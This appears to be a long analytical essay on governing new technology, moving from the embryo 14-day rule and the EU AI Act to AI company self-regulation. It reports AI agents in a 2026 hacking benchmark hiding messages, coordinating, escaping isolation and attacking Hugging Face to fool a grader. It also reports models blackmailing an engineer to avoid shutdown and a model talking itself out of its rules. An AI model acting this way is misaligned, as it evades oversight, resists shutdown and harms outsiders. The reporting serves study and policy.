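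The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report, declines to say when a person begins. The committee thought this question looked factual but was partly a moral judgement. Like the scientists at Asilomar, it chose a narrower question, in this case how people ought to treat an embryo. The members agreed that a human embryo should have a special status, though not necessarily that of a child, and that nobody should use one for research that could be done on animals or in some other way.

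A laboratory can't follow a rule as vague as "special status", so the committee looked for a time limit. An embryo develops continuously and no stage matters more than the others, so the committee could not derive a limit from biology. Medical and scientific organisations proposed the beginning of implantation in the womb (about day 6), the end of implantation (days 11 to 13), day 14, and day 17, when the nervous system starts to form. People who cared only about pain could accept a limit shortly before day 22, when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close.

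The biologist Anne McLaren, a member of the Warnock committee, suggested basing the limit on human embryo research on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears about 15 days after fertilisation. An embryo can't split into identical twins after that, so this is arguably when one particular individual begins. The committee set the limit at 14 days, a decision that Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019) dates to a meeting on 9 November 1983. Warnock later gave a practical reason for choosing a number: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

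The committee also wanted a licensing authority independent of the government and research institutions, and wanted Parliament to make it a crime to grow an embryo past the limit. Parliament enacted both proposals in 1990.

Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all embryo research, and four more opposed creating embryos for research, so nine supported the full recommendation. Outside the committee, both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, since an embryo of 13 days is hardly different from one of 15. They also complained that the committee had avoided the most important question. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, answers that the committee's job was to find a compromise that respected incompatible views, not to produce the most consistent moral theory. Scientists had a strong reason to accept the compromise, because they might otherwise face a ban. In February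 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have banned embryo research, though it never became law.

The 14-day limit on human embryo research went untested for 26 years because scientists could keep embryos alive for only about a week. In 2016, a team in Britain and another in the United States kept them alive for nearly two weeks. Both stopped by day 14, although according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* only the British team was legally required to. The American team was following an international norm.

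Once scientists could grow human embryos to the 14-day research limit, they had a reason to extend it. The British regulator, the HFEA, recommended an extension to 28 days in 2024 (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (December 2026) recommended 30 days, which would let researchers study how the neural tube closes and might help to explain miscarriages and some birth defects. Scientists would have to justify a specific limit for each project beyond 14 days, which the regulator would enforce as a condition of their licence.

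The council's working group spent 18 months studying how long researchers should be allowed to grow human embryos in the lab and consulted 110 members of the public, according to 许 (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese news report. The group also considered a 56-day limit, but the public liked that less than the 30 days the council recommended. The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut objects that useful discoveries don't justify removing an ethical boundary. He points out that nobody may destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain for research, even if the person consents and the experiment would certainly teach doctors something.

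Hurlbut's worry is reasonable, because a limit that moved whenever scientists reached it would not limit anything. But the 14-day limit did not move as soon as they reached it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) recounts that the council looked at the question in 2017 and found too little reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments. The legal limit is still 14 days, and Parliament may reject the new proposal.

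### From EU guidelines to legal duties

In 2018, the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts to write ethical guidance on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) begins with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system reached a decision. The group derived seven requirements from these principles, along with a list of questions that companies could voluntarily use to check their own systems.

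The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned most of the seven requirements in the 2019 "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" into law for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Act's preamble cites the guidelines.

| Requirement in 2019 | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
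| Technical robustness and safety | Suitable levels of accuracy, reliability and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Standards for the data used in training and testing |
| Transparency | Instructions for the organisations that use the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data, and in some cases an assessment of effects on people's rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
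| Accountability | Quality management, record-keeping and fines |

The EU AI Act turns the principle of respect for human autonomy into a duty of human oversight. When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule is much better than the principle alone because an inspector can check whether it was followed. But the Act lets EU or national law waive the second check for police and border guards, who are among the most likely users. Someone the police mistake for a suspect may therefore have less protection than a customer whom a shop mistakes for a thief.

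It is hard to know how much the guidelines contributed to the Act. Much of its structure comes from European product safety law, and governments and the European Parliament negotiated over it for three years. Lawmakers might have required accurate records and reliable software without help from ethicists. The guidelines' clearest contribution was a list of concerns that officials, companies and campaigners already recognised when negotiations began.

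Several duties also remain vague. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy means little until engineers agree on technical standards, and those standards were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses written ethics to train its AI system, Claude. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the first version of Claude's "constitution", in 2022, had fewer than 350 words. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, is a long document that explains the company's reasons and credits several Claude models as contributors.

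The document uses words such as "good" in their ordinary sense and does not commit Claude to a moral theory. It relies mostly on Claude's judgement but sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. It also asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its own ethical views, because training might have given it bad values without anybody noticing. This is sensible while alignment is unsolved. It protects people from Claude's moral mistakes, but it does not protect them from moral mistakes made by Anthropic.

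The best evidence on whether a constitution affects a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic's own experiments. In one test, a model working for a fictional company learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models often tried to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

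The researchers also compared teaching right actions with teaching the reasons for them. A model misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of AI systems resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate dropped to about 3%. The researchers got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a *person* facing an ethical dilemma. This result is more impressive because those conversations didn't resemble the tests.

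The company that wrote the constitution also ran these experiments, mostly on its smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test, and they don't claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested that danger on a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They taught it a short constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. Halfway through one experiment, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of test requests, versus 82% for the same model without the constitution. By the end, the two were about equal. The model with the constitution had also learned to argue that its rules did not apply, which it did before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model. Versions of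 the constitution that explained the reasons for the rules did little better than one that only listed the rules.

These results may be compatible, because reasons seem to help a model apply its values in an unfamiliar situation but don't protect those values from later training that rewards the opposite. Even when later training doesn't deliberately reward bad behavior, it is uncertain how well the effects of such documents last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their documents survived later training. The documents and models differed, so neither result settles whether such effects generally last.

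The content of a constitution also matters. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical final training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics using four constitutions. The constitutions changed the answers most on patients' autonomy and on justice, and hardly at all on doing good, where the models already scored well. No constitution improved the scores on every principle. Anthropic's choice of words can therefore affect how a model responds when a patient refuses treatment, even though the patient has no say in the wording.

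### Whether ethics changes what people do

Ethics documents have a weaker record with human readers. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 workplace dilemmas. Some of them first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to their answers.

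The study can't rule out a modest effect. If half the 168 participants saw the code, the share choosing a given answer could differ between the groups by up to 15 percentage points by chance. The participants also read the code only once, by themselves, and faced no consequences. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on just handing people a code, but little evidence about a code that colleagues discuss and a professional body enforces.

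In 2020, Stanford University began to withhold funding from applicants to one of its AI grant programmes until they had completed an ethics review. Applicants had to describe how their research might harm society and what they would do about it, then discuss their answers with a panel from several disciplines. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel considered 41 proposals in the first year of this Ethics and Society Review. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

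The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. There was no comparison group, and grant recipients may speak too favorably of a process that controls their funding. Still, the panel reached researchers before they started, when their plans were easy to change.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement on the wider effects of their work. By then they had usually finished the research, so writing the statement could change the paper more easily than the project. Of more than 9,000 submissions, the organisers sent 13 to ethics reviewers. They rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset. These few decisions had an effect because the organisers could refuse a paper. The next year, a checklist replaced the compulsory statement.

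Technology companies seldom give their ethics staff that kind of power. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who did this work for a 2023 study. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and could rarely express their results in the numbers that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on, and raising a problem could put their careers at risk. In 26 interviews for an earlier study by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, practitioners described companies that mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or a new law.

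Interview studies are better at showing how a process fails than how often. People who feel ignored may be more willing to be interviewed, and the studies did not include the executives who overruled the participants. Still, the two studies' findings are consistent with the results from Stanford and NeurIPS, where reviewers had influence because they controlled something researchers wanted.

### Principles without power

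In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues that AI guidelines resemble medical ethics in form but lack its strengths. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and they have a long professional history, tested ways of applying their principles, and licences they can lose. AI developers have much less of each. They also work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their products affect, many of whom they never meet.

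Mittelstadt is right that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, but his comparison with medicine also suggests a remedy. People built medicine's licences and disciplinary bodies partly by appealing to principles, and he suggests licensing the developers of high-risk AI. The seven requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines were not binding, but lawmakers could use them when they wrote the AI Act.

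A harsher criticism is that companies promote ethics to avoid regulation, a practice known as *ethics washing*. Thomas Metzinger, who later proposed the moratorium on artificial suffering, was a member of the EU expert group. By his count, four of its 52 members were ethicists. He and a colleague had the task of drafting "red lines", or things that nobody should ever do with AI in Europe. Their examples included autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. In a newspaper article in April 2019, he wrote that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and that the final guidelines used only "critical concerns" instead.

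Metzinger's testimony is strong because he was present, though he also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. The guidelines did not prevent regulation. The AI Act later banned social scoring, and the ban took effect in February 2025, so industry delayed that red line but did not defeat it. Metzinger's complaint was accurate about autonomous weapons, however. The Act exempts military systems, and this was the one red line that governments themselves had a reason to resist.

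In *From ethics washing to ethics bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that critics who dismiss all ethics as public relations confuse moral reasoning with the way companies use it. To accuse a company of ethics washing, a critic must make a moral judgement about what it ought to do instead. Her argument defends moral philosophy, but it doesn't defend a company ethics board that has no power to stop a launch.

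### What separates the cases that worked

The 14-day limit is the most successful of these safeguards, even though there was no agreement behind it. It works because an inspector can check it against a laboratory's records, and the inspector works for a body that gains nothing from the experiment and can take away the licence. Stanford's panel and the conference organisers had a weaker form of this power. Anthropic's constitution changes how its models behave, but the company writes it, trains the models on it, runs most of the tests and can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

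A good measure also has to track the same thing over time. The 14-day limit on embryo research does this because an embryo reaches roughly the same stage on day 14 now as it did in 1984. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a training run is just as easy to write down, but as algorithms improved, developers could train more capable models each year without exceeding it.

Timing also helped, because in 1990 the limit did not stop any experiment that scientists could do, and it protected their other work from a complete ban. AI companies would give up much more by accepting limits on models they already sell. Something no company has yet, such as the closed loop in which AI builds its successor without people, may be easier to regulate now than after investors have paid for it.

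## Whether developers can regulate themselves

Frontier AI companies still design most of the safeguards on their own models and usually judge whether those safeguards are good enough. *Self-regulation* means that companies set, monitor and enforce their own rules, alone or as an industry. The US government prefers this policy for AI. In September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

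A company that polices itself has to prevent harm, detect the harm it fails to prevent, and repair the damage. It may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

### The case for self-regulation

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They hold the weights and training records, and they employ most of the people who can interpret them, at salaries few government agencies could match. They can also act faster than regulators. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks of discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026.

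Amodei thinks competition can make companies more careful. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice, staff and customers ask its rivals why they haven't, and the rivals copy it. Safety frameworks spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to publish their own.

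But rivals most readily copy practices that are easy and visible. Writing a framework takes a few people some months. A rival that postponed training for six weeks, as Anthropic did, would lose much of its lead, and outsiders could hardly verify the delay. Companies can also copy each other's carelessness, because when one drops a burdensome precaution, its rivals have a reason to drop it too.

### Why companies may do too little

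The executives who decide whether a model is safe enough to launch usually gain from launching it. Even honest executives may spend too little on safety, because much of the damage from an accident falls on other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and would prevent accidents expected to do $1 billion of damage. Installing it would leave society $700 million better off. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the company bear only a fifth of the damage, the safeguard would save the company only $200 million, leaving it $100 million worse off.

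Companies can also free ride on one another's safety efforts. After a disaster, the public may blame the whole industry, so every company benefits when the others are careful, but each would rather leave the expense of being careful to its rivals. An industry can solve this problem by punishing members that cheat, but there is usually no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise.

Nobody can learn from extinction or compensate its victims, so self-regulation has to prevent the worst harms the first time. The table compares the three jobs.

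| Job | The company's advantage | What it has reason to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | It knows the model and can change it | Delaying a profitable launch |
| Detecting harm | It has the records of what the model did | Creating evidence that others could use against it |
| Repairing harm | It can stop the model and fix the flaw | Paying for losses and admitting fault |

### Chemicals, nuclear power and air pollution

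In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and later that decade their trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution and safety. In its early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

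Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that several thousand factories reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Without penalties, the programme apparently attracted companies that wanted a better reputation, whether or not they intended to improve their factories.

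Two 2013 papers by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicate this result. They compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by about two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI companies may regulate themselves well when a failure would hurt their customers and badly when it would hurt outsiders, such as Hugging Face, which was not involved in the tests OpenAI was running.

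The American nuclear industry regulated itself better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at any reactor could have led the government to close them all.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Its leaders presented the grades to the chief executives in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer took them into account. A government regulator could also close a plant. In 1987, the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO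 put pressure on the owner's board, and senior executives left.

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, doesn't account for all of that improvement, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that both INPO and the government regulator had missed: acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

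In the 1980s, most nuclear companies also had a regional monopoly, an advantage that AI companies lack, so they could share safety lessons with each other without losing customers.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines a US government programme under which companies that looked for their own violations and reported them could get lower fines. The study covers industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law.

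| Scheme | Who checked | What enforced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in its early years | The members themselves | Almost nothing | Slower pollution cuts, but fewer accidents |
| INPO | Visiting inspectors | Peer pressure, insurance and a regulator that could close plants | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | The companies, with government inspectors as a backstop | Ordinary fines | Companies kept promises more often under close surveillance |

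### What AI companies promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main promises: to test models internally and externally before release, to invest in cybersecurity, to label AI-generated content and to share information about risks.

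In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made these commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was only just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what the companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security could also score zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish every detail of their defences, but a promise that no outsider can check does little to reassure the public. A confidential inspection could have tested the promise without helping thieves.

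The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a wider range of practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−. None of the eight got higher than a D on "existential safety", which includes having a credible plan for controlling superintelligence. A panel of outside experts assigned the grades before the Hugging Face breach.

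### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy included the most demanding promise in the early safety frameworks, which was to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI gave itself more flexibility. In April 2025, it added that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly.

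In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise. Its revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company would now consider delaying its work if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued. The company also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for reducing those risks.

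Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a careful developer that stopped would leave the frontier to careless ones. Regular risk reports might also do more good than a promise the company no longer intended to keep. But a promise to stop matters only when a company would lose something by stopping, and it would lose the most when rivals are racing. By the time Senator Sanders reminded the companies of their promises in August, Anthropic had weakened its own.

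When Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some training later in the year, they chose the dates, length and exceptions themselves, and could have chosen not to delay.

### How OpenAI lost control of its agents

The breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented test of whether an AI company can detect and correct its own mistakes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. It was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems.

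In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden code. Tens of thousands of agents worked on the exercises at once, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

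Some of the 898 exercises were impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a service that OpenAI used for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

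Within hours, the agents could produce the hidden code for any exercise, but they believed that an automated marker would also check how they had obtained it. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the marker worked so that they could fool it. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to help. OpenAI's version of the marker did not check how the agents had obtained the code, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

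The table combines OpenAI's account with the one in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the software service fails, then rebuilds the service |
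| 8 July | Agents in the resumed tests set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents gain the ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
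| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The victim noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, and for part of that time it thought it might be a victim too. Meanwhile, the agents took control of a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network.

The people leading the response on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen in late May. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Better technology might have helped, but OpenAI's main failures were not using the software it had and not passing on a warning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York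 Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

### What OpenAI corrected

OpenAI's response was expensive. Besides pausing training, it locked away the research model's weights, built more isolated test environments and restricted their internet access. Software must now monitor the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

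OpenAI now also rewards its models during training for recognising that a task is broken and for asking for help or stopping, because a model that never gives up will keep looking for ways around an impossible task. It is also training agents not to trust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. In the July attack, one agent raised doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead.

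These measures address the known causes of the breach, but outsiders have to rely heavily on OpenAI's word that they work. METR reported in October that it had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR's findings are a good argument for outside testing, since OpenAI had already reviewed its own monitoring after the breach.

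The investigation by Wijk and colleagues also shows how much access a willing company can give. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment. But OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It also agreed with them in advance on seven questions, which did not include whether its safeguards were adequate or its repairs would work.

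The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its analysis, which was also too favourable to the agents, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. They still call the exercise an excellent precedent. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Companies can still refuse, and those with more to hide have more reason to do so.

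### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the company's response to the breach; and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

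The three researchers gave different accounts of their dismissals. In Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

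Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published evidence who is right. A frontier company has secrets it should protect, even from safety staff who don't need to know them. The researchers have reputations to defend. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, they could make the remaining staff afraid to report problems, because those staff don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an outside evaluator would reduce that fear without exposing any secrets.

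The law gives such employees only partial protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

### The White House Accord

An executive order issued by President Trump in June 2026 had already invited developers to submit their most advanced systems for national security checks for up to a month before release, though Newsday (2026) notes that they could decline. The government kept the details of the process confidential. In a September letter released by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish those details.

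On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' dangerous abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
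- **An internal checking team.** Its members confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses the controls.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the company's teams and the auditor, and makes sure that repairs happen.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu.

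Much of the voluntary White House AI safety accord was not new. In 2023, several of the same companies had promised internal and external testing. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the leading companies already had internal controls, which do not always work.

It is unclear whether the accord would have prevented the July breach. A checking team might have noticed that the monitoring software did not cover hacking tests, and a board committee might have asked what happened to the warning from late May. But an auditor who looked only at models on sale would have missed the internal research model. The accord can help if its standards cover everything a company trains, including systems it never intends to release.

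*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies met a White House task force on 3 December and agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with no penalty for being late. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

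### Who pays the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the problem is real because a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one or replace a strict one.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

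AI companies could adopt the same arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because smoke from a chimney is easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive. An auditor could still check simple facts, such as which training runs the monitoring software covered and how long staff took to respond to an alert.

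### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators might have been present in late May, when the first warning signs appeared, but an auditor who visits once a year probably would not have been. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit such evaluators, but outsiders' public reports so far come from shorter visits, such as the six days Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI. In their October letter, the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise and said they feared it would give outside evaluators less access.

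Bank supervisors have worked inside large American banks for decades. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. He found that they often deferred to the banks they oversaw. Their experience suggests that evaluators who share an office with an AI company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each new group would need time to learn how the company works.

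Bank supervisors also work for an agency that can order a bank to change. An evaluator at an AI company can only advise, publish or leave, and under terms like those of the July investigation, the company can limit what the evaluator publishes. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to admit embedded evaluators, but in the United States they currently do so by choice.

### What binding rules add

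The European Union's AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and restrict its sale. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, as Enterprise DNA notes.

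The Act leaves room for self-regulation. Developers, academics and other experts helped draft a code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Unlike the accord, the Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

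| | White House Accord | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Six companies that volunteered | Developers training models with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who checks | Company staff and an auditor the company hires | State officials | The European Commission |
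| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to keep a model off the market | None | None | Yes, within the EU |

Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal about 11 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would equal about 11 days.

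A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If skipping a safety check would earn Anthropic $100 million, and officials had a 50% chance of proving it, one maximum fine under SB 53 would cost the company $500,000 on average, far too little to deter it. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its second-quarter rate, the largest fine under the AI Act would be about $1.4 billion, or roughly $690 million on average. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost under either law.

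SB 53's best feature is that it makes a company's own promises enforceable, because the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its published framework. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version with an explanation. The law may even encourage vague promises, since it is harder to prove that a company has broken them.

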